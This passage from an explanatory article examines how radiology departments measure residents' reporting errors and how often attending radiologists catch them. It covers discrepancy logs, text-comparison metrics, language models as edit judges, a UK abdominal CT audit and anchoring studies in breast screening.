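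Departments nevertheless use these rates to judge residents. At the hospital studied in *Attending Radiologist Variability and Its Effect on Radiology Resident Discrepancy Rates*, a resident who had read more than 200 X-rays and 50 CT scans needed attention if their rate of significant discrepancies exceeded 1.5% for X-rays or 4.0% for CT. The researchers compared these benchmarks with their simulated rates for an average resident, which the table gives as means and standard deviations.

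| Examination | Benchmark | 95th percentile in simulation | Simulated average resident | Real residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 1.5% | 1.38% | 0.88% ± 0.28 | 1.11% ± 0.82 |
| Bone and joint X-ray | 1.5% | 2.53% | 1.53% ± 0.56 | 1.73% ± 1.32 |
| Chest CT | 4.0% | 5.83% | 2.96% ± 1.67 | 3.01% ± 2.31 |
| Abdomen and pelvis CT | 4.0% | 3.59% | 1.97% ± 0.93 | 2.13% ± 1.26 |
| Head CT | 4.0% | 3.55% | 1.71% ± 1.00 | 1.86% ± 1.33 |

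The benchmark for bone and joint X-rays was too strict, since the mean rate for an average resident was slightly above it. The chest CT benchmark was also too strict, because it was only about 0.6 standard deviations above the simulated mean and many average residents would have exceeded it. The researchers considered the other three benchmarks appropriate.

They also concluded that attendings' habits have a large effect on residents' rates, but the spread in the simulation seems to come from something simpler. If a resident reads *n* scans and each has the same probability *q* of a discrepancy, chance alone gives the resident's rate a standard deviation of

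$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

Residents read an average of 103 chest CTs, and the simulated rate was 2.96%. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a spread of 1.67 percentage points, exactly matching the simulation. The formula also reproduces the other four spreads to within 0.01 points. A resident whose scans go to many attendings gets some strict ones and some lenient ones, and these differences seem to average out, leaving only the chance variation expected in small samples.

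For X-rays, discrepancy rates varied far more among the real residents than among the simulated ones, so luck can't explain all of the variation. Residents who read more X-rays had lower rates, with a correlation of −0.65 for chest X-rays and −0.61 for bones and joints. Practice may have made them better, or the better residents may have worked faster.

Attendings' habits still determine the overall level of the rate, which is what matters for estimating *p*. If every attending at the hospital logged half as many discrepancies, every resident's rate and the benchmark calculated from those rates would fall by half, and the same residents would stand out as before. The hospital can use such a benchmark to identify a resident who is doing worse than the others, but not to determine how often any of them are wrong.

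### Counting the edits by computer

Instead of relying on the log, a department can use a computer to compare each draft with the final report. This detects corrections even if the attending didn't log them, but it also detects every change of style.

One common measure is Jaccard similarity. Applied to words, it is the number of distinct words that appear in both reports divided by the number that appear in either:

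$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A score of 1 means the two sets of words are identical. If the resident writes "No acute fracture of the left hip" and the attending deletes "No", six of the seven words remain, so the similarity is 0.86, even though the diagnosis is now the opposite. If the attending instead rewrites the sentence as "Left hip intact without fracture", the meaning barely changes but the similarity falls to 0.33.

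*Quantifying Radiology Residents' Learning Curves in Report Writing Performance Through Report Comparison* (Vosshenrich, Guntli and colleagues, 2024) applies this measure to 246,984 reports by 53 residents at University Hospital Basel. It distinguishes between a draft, which is the resident's unsupervised first attempt, and a preliminary report, which the resident writes after going through the case with an attending. The table shows the mean similarity of each to the final report.

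| | First-year residents | Fifth-year residents |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Preliminary report, after readout | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Much of the editing happens at the readout, before the resident submits a preliminary report, so a discrepancy rate based only on preliminary reports would exclude it. The text-comparison scores improve steadily with experience, while discrepancy rates in the large US series are nearly flat. Text comparison may pick up progress that the logs don't record. Residents may also be learning to write the way their attendings like, which is useful but has little to do with accuracy.

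The Basel radiologists had earlier used the measure to look for signs of fatigue in 117,402 reports. On Fridays, mean similarity fell from 0.85 for reports dictated at 8 a.m. to 0.69 at 5 p.m., and it recovered somewhat after lunch breaks. Resident fatigue is a reasonable explanation, but the pattern would be the same if afternoon cases were harder or attendings edited more at that hour.

In *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020) looked at 78,625 preliminary reports from the same hospital and found that attendings added or deleted an average of 4.1 words in a report of about 131. The words they changed most often were "right", "left", "one" and "none", each about once every 9 to 14 reports. In German, "one" and "none" are *eine* and *keine*, which speech recognition software easily confuses. Because the reports were preliminary,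 these mistakes had remained after a joint review with an attending.

Changes to "left" or "right" were more than 100 times as common as the left-right errors that other researchers had found in finished reports. Some of the changes came from adding or removing a whole finding, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the size of the gap suggests that attendings catch many of these errors, most of which they would have little reason to log as a resident's misreading of the scan.

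Word counts still depend partly on the reviewer. Neuroradiologists in Basel changed 9.2 words per report, while the chest and musculoskeletal sections each changed 2.1. Part of this difference comes from the kind of scan, and part from how each section writes. In the description of findings, sections that used structured templates had 0.2 words changed per report, compared with 2.0 for those that wrote in prose. Moving a sentence from one part of the report to another also counts as both a deletion and an addition.

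Other departments count the characters changed in review. They use Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Ridley's *Measuring report changes helps track resident performance* describes a Thomas Jefferson University study that divided this distance by the length of the final report. The average was 10.6% across 8,912 MRI reports by six trainees. The figure fell as each trainee gained experience, with fewer edits after roughly 500 to 1,000 reports. Kevin Pan, who presented the results, left open whether the trainees had become more competent or had adapted to their attendings' style, and the measure can't distinguish the two. It also doesn't reflect how serious an error is. Changing "left" to "right" takes four edits, or 0.4% of a 1,000-character report, but without that correction a surgeon could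 operate on the healthy kidney.

### Language models as judges of the edits

A language model can in principle separate a change of diagnosis from a change of style. Verdone, Cardall and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 5,000 pairs of breast imaging reports from New York University, each with a resident's draft and the attending's final version. The model summarized the differences in each pair, then listed the most common problems across all 5,000 summaries. These were unclear descriptions (35%), inconsistent terminology (32%) and the omission of key findings that were in the attending's report (28%). The model derived these percentages from its own summaries, so they are only a rough guide.

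Verdone and colleagues tested the model's judgment more carefully on 100 other pairs. The model agreed with the majority of four attendings in 90.5% of cases on whether the resident had left out or added an important finding, and in 78.3% on whether the resident had described the findings properly. The attendings also disagreed with each other most about descriptions, because it is often unclear whether a difference in wording matters. Some of the department's 18 teaching attendings report the size and position of every cyst, while others write only that both breasts have benign cysts.

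The researchers excluded pairs from the test if the draft and the final report differed by 50 characters or fewer. This removes many trivial edits, but it also removes any report in which the attending only changed "left" to "right" or deleted a "no". The results therefore don't show whether the model would notice a short correction that reverses the meaning.

In *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER*, Pearson, Adnan and Abdallah (2025) asked four language models to rate the similarity of two reports out of 10, first for identical reports and then for reports that were supposed to differ by a single negation. Llama 3.1 gave the identical pairs an average of 9.7 and the altered pairs 8.7. The other three models lowered their scores by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, and two of them gave identical reports about 8. These models were small enough for a hospital to run on its own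 servers, and larger ones may well do better.

Pearson and colleagues got better results by adding a program that extracts the medical terms from both reports. Llama then judges whether each shared term has the same meaning in both. The score is the number of matching terms divided by that number plus a penalty for the others:

$$\frac{N_{\text{match}}}{N_{\text{match}} + 2N_{\text{missing}} + 1.5N_{\text{mismatch}} + N_{\text{surplus}}}$$

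A missing term appears only in the final report, a surplus term appears only in the draft, and a mismatched term appears in both with a different meaning. On 115 pairs of reports, the rounded score matched a radiologist's rating in 67% of cases, compared with 57% for simple word overlap. The weights depend on the type of difference, not on its importance. With 10 matching terms, the score falls to 0.83 whether the resident missed a harmless cyst or an aneurysm.

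*Evaluation of radiology residents' reporting skills using large language models* (Atsukawa, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the changes attendings made to 900 CT and MRI reports by nine first-year residents in Osaka. Attendings added a missing abnormal finding to 61% of the reports from the first three months of the year and 46% of those from the last three. They corrected the interpretation or diagnosis in 13% of the reports from the first period and 8% from the last. These figures are far above the 1% to 3% of major discrepancies in the large US logs, but they include findings of every degree of importance, and beginners wrote the reports.

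GPT-4o was also least reliable on changes of interpretation or diagnosis, the category that mattered most. Atsukawa and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On these changes, GPT-4o's kappa with two radiologists was only 0.29 and 0.43, while the radiologists' kappa with each other was 0.84. On missing findings, GPT-4o's kappa with the two radiologists was 0.72 and 0.70.

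Models may also report too many differences. In *From Revisions to Insights*, a model found an average of 2.98 discrepancies per pair of synthetic neuroradiology reports, while human raters found 2.43. Health Imaging's *How GPT-4 can improve radiology resident report feedback* describes how researchers at Emory University Hospital gave 250 pairs of reports to GPT-4 and asked it to identify important findings that the resident had missed. A later review, *Use of large language models for providing automated feedback in medical imaging*, gives GPT-4's accuracy on this task as 79.2%.

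That may be good enough for teaching, since a resident can ignore a mistaken comment, but it isn't for measuring a rare event. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 drafts have a major discrepancy, and a model classifies 79% of both the discrepant and the concordant pairs correctly. It would flag 16 of the 20, along with about 206 pairs that have no major discrepancy. A radiologist would then need to check the 222 flagged pairs, which is still much less work than checking all 1,000.

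### Errors in both reports

Even a perfect comparison of the two texts would understate trainee error. It would find every correction, logged or not, and so raise *r* to 100%. With *f* still at zero, it would measure *p* × *c*, the share of drafts that were wrong and that the attending corrected. In Department 2, the measured rate would double from 1.7% to 3.4%, but the true rate is 5%. The remaining 1.6% would still be counted as agreements because the draft and the final report contain the same error.

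All of these measures use the attending's report as the standard, so they miss shared errors just as the log does. Verdone and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their study, in which nobody reviewed the images again. Shared errors are probably not rare, because trainees often omit findings, and an omission leaves no incorrect sentence in the draft for the attending to question. In Nottingham, 45 of the 56 discrepancies (80%) that Dean and colleagues considered significant or major were findings the registrar hadn't mentioned.

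A model that analyzes the images could help, but the task in RADAR is narrower than finding missed errors. Sun and colleagues gave models a CT scan, a preliminary report and a proposed edit, and asked whether the images supported the edit. They added 203 deliberately false edits to the real ones. Gemini-3-Pro did best, choosing correctly between "agree", "partially agree" and "disagree" for 69% of the test edits. A model that always answered "agree" would have scored 48%. Newer models may do better, but the task would still leave out a tumor that both radiologists overlooked, because neither would have proposed an edit for it. To count those errors, a radiologist has to read the images again, ideally without seeing either report, or researchers have to follow the patients until the missed disease becomes apparent.

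## How often the reviewer lets an error through

To calculate how often a reviewer catches errors, researchers need the draft, the final report, and either another reading of the same images or a later event, such as an operation, that shows what was wrong with the patient. Few studies of trainee drafts have that third source. The most useful study that does is a UK national audit of abdominal CT, in which consultants corrected about two-thirds of the provisional reports that contained a major error and left about a fifth unchanged.

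### What a third source adds

Once researchers know the right answer, or have a good approximation of it, they can place every reviewed draft in one of five groups:

| Draft | Final report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Nothing to correct |
| Wrong | Right | Corrected |
| Wrong | Same error | Endorsed error |
| Wrong | Changed, but still wrong | Failed correction |
| Right | Wrong | Introduced error |

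A department that compares only the two reports can't tell a correction from an introduced error, or an endorsed error from a correct draft.

Most studies of residents have this problem. *Etiology and disposition associated with radiology discrepancies on emergency department patients* (2019) describes 174 discrepancies among 81,201 examinations at Penn State's medical center in Hershey. It lists its reliance on a single attending's final reading as a limitation. Sixteen of the patients returned to the emergency department, and 10 of them had more imaging there. Those scans might have shown whether the resident or the attending was right, but the researchers counted them only as extra care.

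Longer follow-up doesn't reveal the errors a reviewer let through if it excludes the cases where the reviewer agreed with the trainee. The two-year follow-up by Dean and colleagues in Nottingham covered only patients with a discrepancy. Any errors the consultant endorsed would be among the other 849 scans, on which the consultant had agreed with the registrar.

*Impact of diagnostic errors on adverse outcomes* shows how a later event can reveal an error that nobody disputed at the time. The researchers started with patients who returned to an emergency department and had a repeat CT or MRI. Three radiologists compared the reports from the two visits. If the reports differed on a critical finding, two of the radiologists went back to the images to decide whether there had been a misdiagnosis, since the disease might instead have progressed between visits. This method finds errors only in patients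 who come back and have another scan, so it misses patients who recover despite a wrong report or go to a different hospital.

A third reading can cover every patient, including those who never return. But the third radiologist may make the same mistake as the first two, and is more likely to if they read the earlier reports before looking at the images.

### The UK audit

Howlett and colleagues ran the audit through the Royal College of Radiologists, and 109 of the 188 eligible departments took part. Each department looked for 25 consecutive patients who had an emergency abdominal CT outside working hours and then a laparotomy (surgery to open the abdomen), and for another 25 who had the scan but no laparotomy. The audit covered 4,931 people scanned from January 2013 onward and excluded injured patients.

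At each hospital, a consultant with experience of abdominal CT acted as the auditor. The auditor was instructed to read the images without knowing what the reports said or who had written them, then open the reports and record any disagreement. If a disagreement looked major, the audit recommended that a second consultant review the case and reach a consensus with the auditor. The auditor's diagnosis was then treated as the correct one.

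For 1,256 patients, an on-site consultant had reviewed the provisional report and written an addendum, so there were three readings to compare. In the table, a report is wrong if it had a major discrepancy with the auditor's reading. Howlett and colleagues report the two groups of patients separately. The percentages of wrong and right reports, and the entire last column, are calculated from their counts.

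| | No laparotomy | Laparotomy | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with an addendum | 621 | 635 | 1,256 |
| **Provisional report wrong** | 35 | 60 | 95 |
| Corrected | 19 (54%) | 45 (75%) | 64 (67%) |
| Endorsed | 12 (34%) | 8 (13%) | 20 (21%) |
| Changed but still wrong | 4 (11%) | 7 (12%) | 11 (12%) |
| **Provisional report right** | 586 | 575 | 1,161 |
| Made wrong by the addendum | 3 (0.5%) | 2 (0.3%) | 5 (0.4%) |
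| **Wrong after the addendum** | 19 | 17 | 36 |

The catch rate was therefore 67%. With only 95 wrong reports, the standard 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 57% to 76%. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater because groups of cases came from the same hospitals.

Review still cut the share of reports with a major discrepancy from 7.6% to 2.9%. Out of every 1,000 provisional reports, about 76 had a major discrepancy. Consultants corrected 51 of these and left 25 uncorrected, and they introduced major discrepancies into four reports that had been right.

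In the 11 failed corrections, the consultant disagreed with the provisional report but replaced it with another wrong answer. If these count as successes because the consultant noticed a problem, consultants succeeded in 75 of the 95 cases (79%). The 67% figure, which excludes them, matters more for the patient, although a failed correction might at least prompt the treating doctors to ask for another opinion.

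The recorded discrepancy rate can understate trainee error even if the reviewer logs every change. In these counts, a perfect comparison of provisional reports with addenda would have found 80 major changes: 64 corrections, 11 failed corrections and five introduced errors. That is 6.4% of the reports, whereas the auditor judged 7.6% to be wrong. The five introduced errors narrowed the gap, because a department would have wrongly counted them against the author of the draft.

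The same calculation for discrepancies of every size, major and minor, gives a slightly lower catch rate:

| All discrepancies, both groups | Reports |
|---|---|
| **Provisional report wrong** | 235 of 1,256 (18.7%) |
| Corrected | 147 (63%) |
| Endorsed | 62 (26%) |
| Changed but still wrong | 26 (11%) |
| **Provisional report right** | 1,021 |
| Made wrong by the addendum | 39 (3.8%) |
| **Wrong after the addendum** | 127 of 1,256 (10.1%) |

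In this table, introduced errors make up 39 of the 127 discrepancies in the addenda (31%), compared with five of 36 (14%) when only major discrepancies count. Some of the 39 are probably matters of opinion on which the auditor happened to agree with the first radiologist. If an addendum reduced a major discrepancy to a minor one, the report counts as corrected in the first table but as still wrong in the second. The 67% may therefore include some reports that the addendum improved but did not fully correct.

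### Hard scans or a misleading draft

After the addendum, 2.9% of the reports had a major discrepancy. When consultants wrote the provisional report themselves, the auditors found major discrepancies in 3.1% of 2,734 reports. The comparison is rough because the two groups of reports covered different scans, but it suggests that reviewing someone else's report raised it only to about the standard of a consultant's own first reading.

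The pattern of errors is very different from what one would expect if the consultant had ignored the draft and read the scan afresh, although this result at first seems to fit that explanation. The addendum was wrong in 33% of cases when the provisional report was wrong, but in only 0.4% when it was right. If the two radiologists' errors had been independent, these percentages would have been about the same.

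One explanation is that some scans are hard for everybody. A registrar and a consultant may both miss a subtle bowel blockage, even if the consultant never sees the registrar's report. The other explanation is that the provisional report influences the consultant, who reads that the bowel is normal and looks at it less carefully. Both probably contribute, but we can't tell from the audit how much each does. Measuring that would require some consultants to read the same scans without the provisional report.

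If shared errors come mainly from hard scans, the catch rate with a different drafter depends on whether that drafter tends to make errors on the scans the reviewer finds hard. If they come mainly from the draft's influence on the reviewer, the catch rate depends on how much the reviewer trusts the new drafter.

The kinds of error in the addenda don't settle the matter either. Of the 36 major discrepancies in addenda, the auditors classified 13 (36%) as missed abnormalities and another 13 (36%) as misdiagnoses. Among all 204 major discrepancies in provisional reports, including reports without an addendum, the shares were 32% and 36%. Consultants did largely eliminate vague reports, which listed too many possible diagnoses without indicating the most likely one, with 20 among the provisional reports and two among the addenda.

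### Corrections that came too late

Among patients who had a laparotomy, 98.3% had a provisional report available before surgery, but only 64.3% of those with an addendum had it available by then. Consultants corrected 45 major errors in this group, but 14 of the corrections were in addenda that weren't available until after the operation. If those 14 don't count as catches, the catch rate for this group falls from 75% to 52% (31 of 60).

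The auditors judged that only one of those 14 patients was harmed, probably because many needed an operation regardless of the report. But across the whole surgical group, including patients whose report had no addendum, errors harmed 36 of the 132 patients with a major discrepancy in the provisional report. Twenty-four had delayed surgery and eight had unnecessary surgery.

### How far to trust the 67%

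Only a quarter of the patients in the audit had an addendum, and their provisional reports had a higher rate of major discrepancies than the rest (7.6% compared with 3.0%). The lower rate comes from subtracting the 95 major discrepancies in this subset from the total of 204, which leaves 109 among the other 3,675 reports. Consultants may have been more likely to write an addendum when they found something to correct. If they sometimes reviewed a report, agreed with it and wrote nothing, the major errors they missed in those reports are among the 109, and the catch rate overstates how often they caught errors.

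Consultants probably approved registrars' reports without an addendum at least occasionally. Of the 61 departments in which registrars reported on-call scans, 48 said that they reviewed those scans the next morning or the next working day. Yet registrars wrote 1,769 of the provisional reports, and even if every addendum in the audit was on one of these, 513 had none. If 20 of the 109 errors were in reports that a consultant had approved without an addendum, the catch rate would be 64 out of 115, or 56%.

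The 67% is also an average over different kinds of drafter. Registrars, on-site consultants, and radiologists working remotely for outside companies all wrote provisional reports, and Howlett and colleagues don't break down the results of review by author. The companies' reports had a major discrepancy rate of 8.7%, compared with 4.6% for registrars. Reviewing consultants may have been more suspicious of outside companies' reports, or found their errors easier to see, so the rate for registrars alone could be higher or lower than 67%.

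The mix of patients probably makes the pooled rate too high for ordinary practice. Departments deliberately collected about as many patients with a laparotomy as without, but most people who have an abdominal CT don't go on to have a laparotomy. The catch rate was only 54% among patients who had no laparotomy. The difference between the groups is borderline statistically significant, so it may be partly chance. If it is real, a hospital with a more typical mix of patients should expect a rate closer to 54% than to 75%.

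Practice has changed since 2013 as well, and nobody has shown whether a consultant today catches more or fewer errors.

### When all three radiologists were wrong

The surgeons' findings give some idea of how often the auditor was mistaken. In 510 surgical patients, the provisional report, the addendum and the auditor all agreed, and the surgeon's findings contradicted them in 39 (7.6%). In another 1,557 surgical patients, there was no addendum and the auditor agreed with the provisional report. The surgeon's findings contradicted both in 134 (8.6%), so agreement from one more radiologist made little difference to how often surgery contradicted the radiologists.

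Not all of these are reading errors, because a CT scan doesn't show every disease and a patient's condition can change between the scan and the operation. For ischemic bowel, for example, in which part of the bowel loses its blood supply, CT reports identified 89.5% of the cases that the auditor diagnosed but only 72.5% of those found at laparotomy. Howlett and colleagues suggest that early ischemia may be hard to diagnose on CT.

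Still, any of the 39 abnormalities that were visible on the scans were endorsed errors, and the audit counted those reports as correct. If 10 were visible and important, for example, the catch rate in the surgical group would fall from 75% to 64%.

Surgery provided another check on the CT reports. Of the 23 patients who had a laparotomy despite a normal report, 13 had something wrong, including appendicitis and ischemic bowel.

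Other research also suggests that a senior radiologist's reading isn't always right. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* reports that specialists missed 5.7% of findings and residents 7.6%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A single specialist auditing the reviewer's work would therefore miss some fractures too, including some that the reviewer had overlooked.

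### Appendicitis in children

Sawyer, Mushtaq and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of overnight on-call radiology residents*, studied 377 children who had an MRI scan for suspected appendicitis at the University of Arizona. They determined which children had appendicitis without relying on a third radiologist. If a child had surgery, they used the laboratory's examination of the removed tissue. If not, they used follow-up visits to confirm that the child had recovered without an operation.

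| | Residents | Attendings |
|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis missed (91 children had it) | 8 | 2 |
| False alarms (286 children did not) | 7 | 3 |
| Total errors | 15 | 5 |

All five of the attendings' errors were also errors by the resident, so the attendings corrected 10 of the 15 wrong drafts, endorsed five and introduced no new errors. The catch rate is 67%, the same as in the UK audit, although with only 15 errors the match is partly luck. The confidence interval runs from roughly 40% to 85%. The paper reports 11 discrepancies between residents and attendings, but these counts imply 10.

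Residents in this study made errors in 4.0% of cases, more than the 2.9% implied by the 97.1% agreement rate.

The study improves on the audit in that all the drafts were by residents and the standard didn't depend on another radiologist's reading. But it tested a single yes-or-no question, and the attending knew to look at the appendix. Sawyer and colleagues also looked at 93 children without appendicitis in whom the attending had found another explanation for the pain, such as a kidney infection. Residents and attendings agreed on only 80.6% of those diagnoses. The researchers didn't check these diagnoses against an independent standard, so the catch rate for this more open-ended task is unknown.

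Follow-up isn't perfect either. A child with mild appendicitis who got better without surgery would count as never having had it. If the resident and the attending had both called the scan normal, their missed diagnosis would count as a correct reading.

### When the resident was right

Reviewers sometimes change a correct draft. *Overnight Resident Interpretation of Torso CT at a Level 1 Trauma Center* covers 4,768 scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis that residents read overnight between 2005 and 2007. Attendings recorded major discrepancies in 112 of them. Two other residents and an attending emergency radiologist then reviewed those 112 scans and agreed with the original resident in 17 (15%). Excluding those 17 lowered the major discrepancy rate from 2.3% to 2.0%.

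The first attending may have been right in some of the 17 cases, despite the panel's view. Two of the panel's three members were residents, who may have been inclined to agree with a fellow resident, and the researchers suggest that the disputed scans may have been complex. Even so, the result fits the UK audit reasonably well. Seventeen unnecessary changes are about 0.4% of the reports that the panel didn't consider wrong, the same as the rate at which UK consultants introduced major errors.

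Introduced errors made up a smaller share of changes in the UK, at five of 80 major changes (6%). Among UK changes of every size, however, the auditor sided with the provisional report in 39 of 212 cases (18%). An attending's correction is therefore much more likely to be right than wrong, but a resident who disagrees with one has a reasonable chance of being right, particularly over a small point.

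The trauma center's study can't provide a catch rate, because the panel reviewed only scans on which the resident and attending had disagreed. AuntMinnie's *Residents' on-call CT reads comparable to faculty's final reports* describes a similar design, in which two residents and a faculty radiologist scored the discrepancies from 502 overnight CT scans. Panels like these can only lower the recorded discrepancy rate, because they can reject false discrepancies but can't add errors that the resident and attending both made.

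### Errors repeated from earlier reports

A report from a patient's previous scan can also mislead a radiologist, in much the same way as a draft. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* uses the terms "satisfaction of report" and "alliterative error" for relying too heavily on a diagnosis in an earlier report.

Kim and Mansfield's *Fool me twice* (2014) covers 656 cases of delayed diagnosis from two military hospitals between 2002 and 2010. According to AuntMinnie's *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams*, radiologists missed the diagnosis again on later examinations in 196 of the cases (30%). X-rays accounted for 54% of the original misses and 60% of the repeated ones. Kim and Mansfield attributed the errors to causes including complacency, insufficient knowledge and poor communication.

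The 30% is not directly comparable with the 21% of wrong reports that UK consultants endorsed. An attending reviewing a draft looks at the same images as the resident, whereas Kim and Mansfield's radiologists were looking at new ones, sometimes from a different type of scan. A tumor may have grown by then and become easier to see, but it may also have been easier to overlook if the later examination was for an unrelated complaint. A radiologist can also miss a tumor that the earlier report missed without having trusted that report.

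Kim's study is good evidence that errors persist from one report to the next, but the way it selected cases means it can't establish how often they persist in everyday practice. According to Diagnostic Imaging, Kim defined an error as a missed diagnosis that a definitive review later corrected, so the study leaves out diagnoses that were never found. Some cases came from conferences on difficult cases, where a tumor that several radiologists missed is more likely to come up than one the next radiologist caught.

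Most radiology errors could easily persist because the report doesn't mention the abnormality, so the next reader has nothing to question. Brady estimates that the radiologist doesn't see the abnormality in 60% to 80% of errors, and sees but misinterprets it in the rest.

*Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* recommends that radiologists study the images and reach a diagnosis before reading earlier reports. The UK auditors were supposed to work in that order, but US rules let the attending choose the order.

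## What makes the attending's check stronger or weaker

Final reports get better if residents write better drafts or if attendings catch more of the errors in them. A stronger check catches a larger share of those errors, and there is very little direct evidence on how the conditions of review change that share. The best evidence about reviewers comes from breast screening, where two people read the same mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Researchers studying specialty and conversation have mostly measured the accuracy of the first report, so any effect on the review is an inference.

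### Before or after seeing the draft

An attending who opens the draft first starts from the resident's opinion. A first opinion can influence later judgment, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The usual remedy, which *Let us talk about mistakes* also recommends, is to interpret the images before reading the draft.

The advice is sensible, but no study seems to have tested it on attendings reviewing residents' drafts. The closest large comparison is the English breast screening program, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. The software can hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) covered 1,119,191 women at 43 centers (this is a different Cooper from the lead author of the series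 on on-call residents). For 34% of the women, the second reader couldn't see the first decision.

When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader had a 74.7% probability of recalling her too if the decision was visible, and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader did not recall her, the probability was 2.3% either way. The study's counts also allow a rough breakdown by whether the program went on to find cancer:

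| | First decision hidden | First decision visible |
|---|---|---|
| First reader recalled, no cancer found: second reader agreed | 55% | 62% |
| First reader recalled, cancer found: second reader agreed | 96% | 97% |
| Cancers that only the second reader picked up, per 10,000 women the first reader had not recalled | 8.0 | 8.4 |

Second readers who could see the first reader's decision left more false alarms uncorrected than those who could not. They caught about as many of the cancers the first reader had missed, so there is no sign that seeing a colleague's "normal" reading made them less alert. If the same held for residents' drafts, reading the draft first would do limited harm, because most of residents' serious errors are omissions.

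It may not hold, though. First readers recall only about 5% of women, so a second reader learns almost nothing from seeing that a colleague didn't recall this one. A draft that describes the bowel as normal is a more specific claim and may anchor the attending more strongly. The centres that hid decisions may also have differed in other ways. Their first readers also recalled slightly fewer women (5.1% compared with 5.3%), although they had no earlier decision to influence them. At six centres that used both methods, hiding the decision was still associated with a lower overall recall rate.

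A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues discuss is less reassuring about missed cancers. The program found 83% of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision and 76% when they could. Cancers that appeared between screenings fell from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 women when the decision was hidden, while false alarms rose from 2.2% to 2.6%. The program switched methods every month, so differences between centres are less of a concern. It also recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, so the second reader could act alone on a suspicion, much as an attending can. However, the number of cancers found at screening didn't differ significantly between the two methods, so the result is only suggestive.

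Anchoring can be much stronger in an experiment. In *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022) showed radiologists a percentage and told them it was another radiologist's estimate of the chance that the next mammogram contained cancer. A computer had actually picked the number at random. The radiologists gave their own estimate before seeing the mammogram and a final estimate after seeing it.

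The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5. In the second of two experiments, 15 radiologists scored 0.71 without the random number and 0.48 with it. They seem to have ignored the mammogram almost completely when they had a supposed colleague's opinion.

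This startling result came from an experiment that made anchoring unusually easy. Each radiologist had to commit to an estimate when the random number was the only information available. They read only 12 mammograms each, so they had little chance to discover that the "colleague" was useless. Some were trainees or specialists in other areas. An attending who has reviewed hundreds of residents' drafts has a much better idea of how far to trust them. Branch and colleagues describe their result as a boundary case and expect the effect to be weaker under most conditions.

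Information given in advance doesn't always affect accuracy. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists accurately identify abnormalities ignore expectations* covers an Australian experiment in which researchers told 22 radiologists how many abnormalities to look for on chest X-rays. A higher number increased their eye movement but didn't change their accuracy. A count is a weaker anchor than a diagnosis because it doesn't indicate where to look or what to conclude.

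There is less evidence from trainees' own cases. AuntMinnie's *How do radiology residents affect mammography reads?* describes research by Hawley and colleagues on recall rates when trainees help to read screening mammograms. They suggest that recall rates may be high because the attending is swayed by what the trainee says or writes, or by marks the trainee has left on the images. They didn't test these explanations separately, but the explanations fit the English finding that second readers are swayed more easily toward a recall than away from one.

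Radiology Business, a trade publication, reports on 100 consecutive discrepancy cases at a UK neuroradiology center. In 36 of them, a trainee had written the report after hours and a consultant had confirmed it. The article raises the possibility of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing opinion. But if trainees drafted 36% of the center's reports, one would expect about 36 such cases even without bias.

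Reading the images first has drawbacks too. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms for which the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision. The second reader recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, so about 530 women had further tests without a cancer diagnosis. An attending who reads the images first would probably also disagree with the resident more often, and would have to work out which of them was right.

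### The reviewer's specialty

An attending who specializes in the part of the body on the scan should be better at spotting a resident's mistakes. The UK audit of abdominal CT partly supports this. Howlett and colleagues found that when consultants wrote the provisional report themselves, those with a gastrointestinal interest had a 32% lower risk of a discrepancy of any size than the others (95% confidence interval 5% to 51%). Their risk of a major discrepancy was 28% lower, but the interval ran from 57% lower to 21% higher, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

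These figures measure how well consultants read a scan, not how well they review a draft. The two skills must overlap, since a reviewer has to recognize a finding to correct it. But a specialist could read accurately from scratch and still approve a plausible draft too quickly, particularly on a routine case.

The audit may also understate the specialists' advantage. In about half the departments, the main auditor was a general radiologist. If a specialist reported a subtle abnormality that the auditor couldn't see, the audit would have counted the specialist as wrong.

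A direct test would compare the catch rates of specialist and general reviewers. The departments recorded who wrote each addendum. General radiologists wrote 908 of the 1,256, and consultants with a gastrointestinal interest wrote 311. The published results don't compare these groups' catch rates, and the 95 provisional reports with a major error are too few for a useful comparison. If specialists reviewed a quarter of them, their catch rate would be based on about 24 cases and have a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points.

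Howlett and colleagues also cite a study of abdominal CT in surgical patients, in which a second or expert reading led to clinically important changes in 146 of 1,071 reports (14%). The figure doesn't show how many changes a general radiologist would have made to the same reports. The remote-reading company's data, in which a matching specialty didn't lower discrepancy rates, are another reason for caution.

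### What the reviewer knows about the drafter

Reviewers seem to defer more to experienced colleagues. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 83,265 sets of mammograms from northeast Scotland. The second reader started without seeing the first reader's opinion but could choose to see both the opinion and the first reader's name. The researchers used kappa to measure agreement in 81 pairs drawn from 11 readers.

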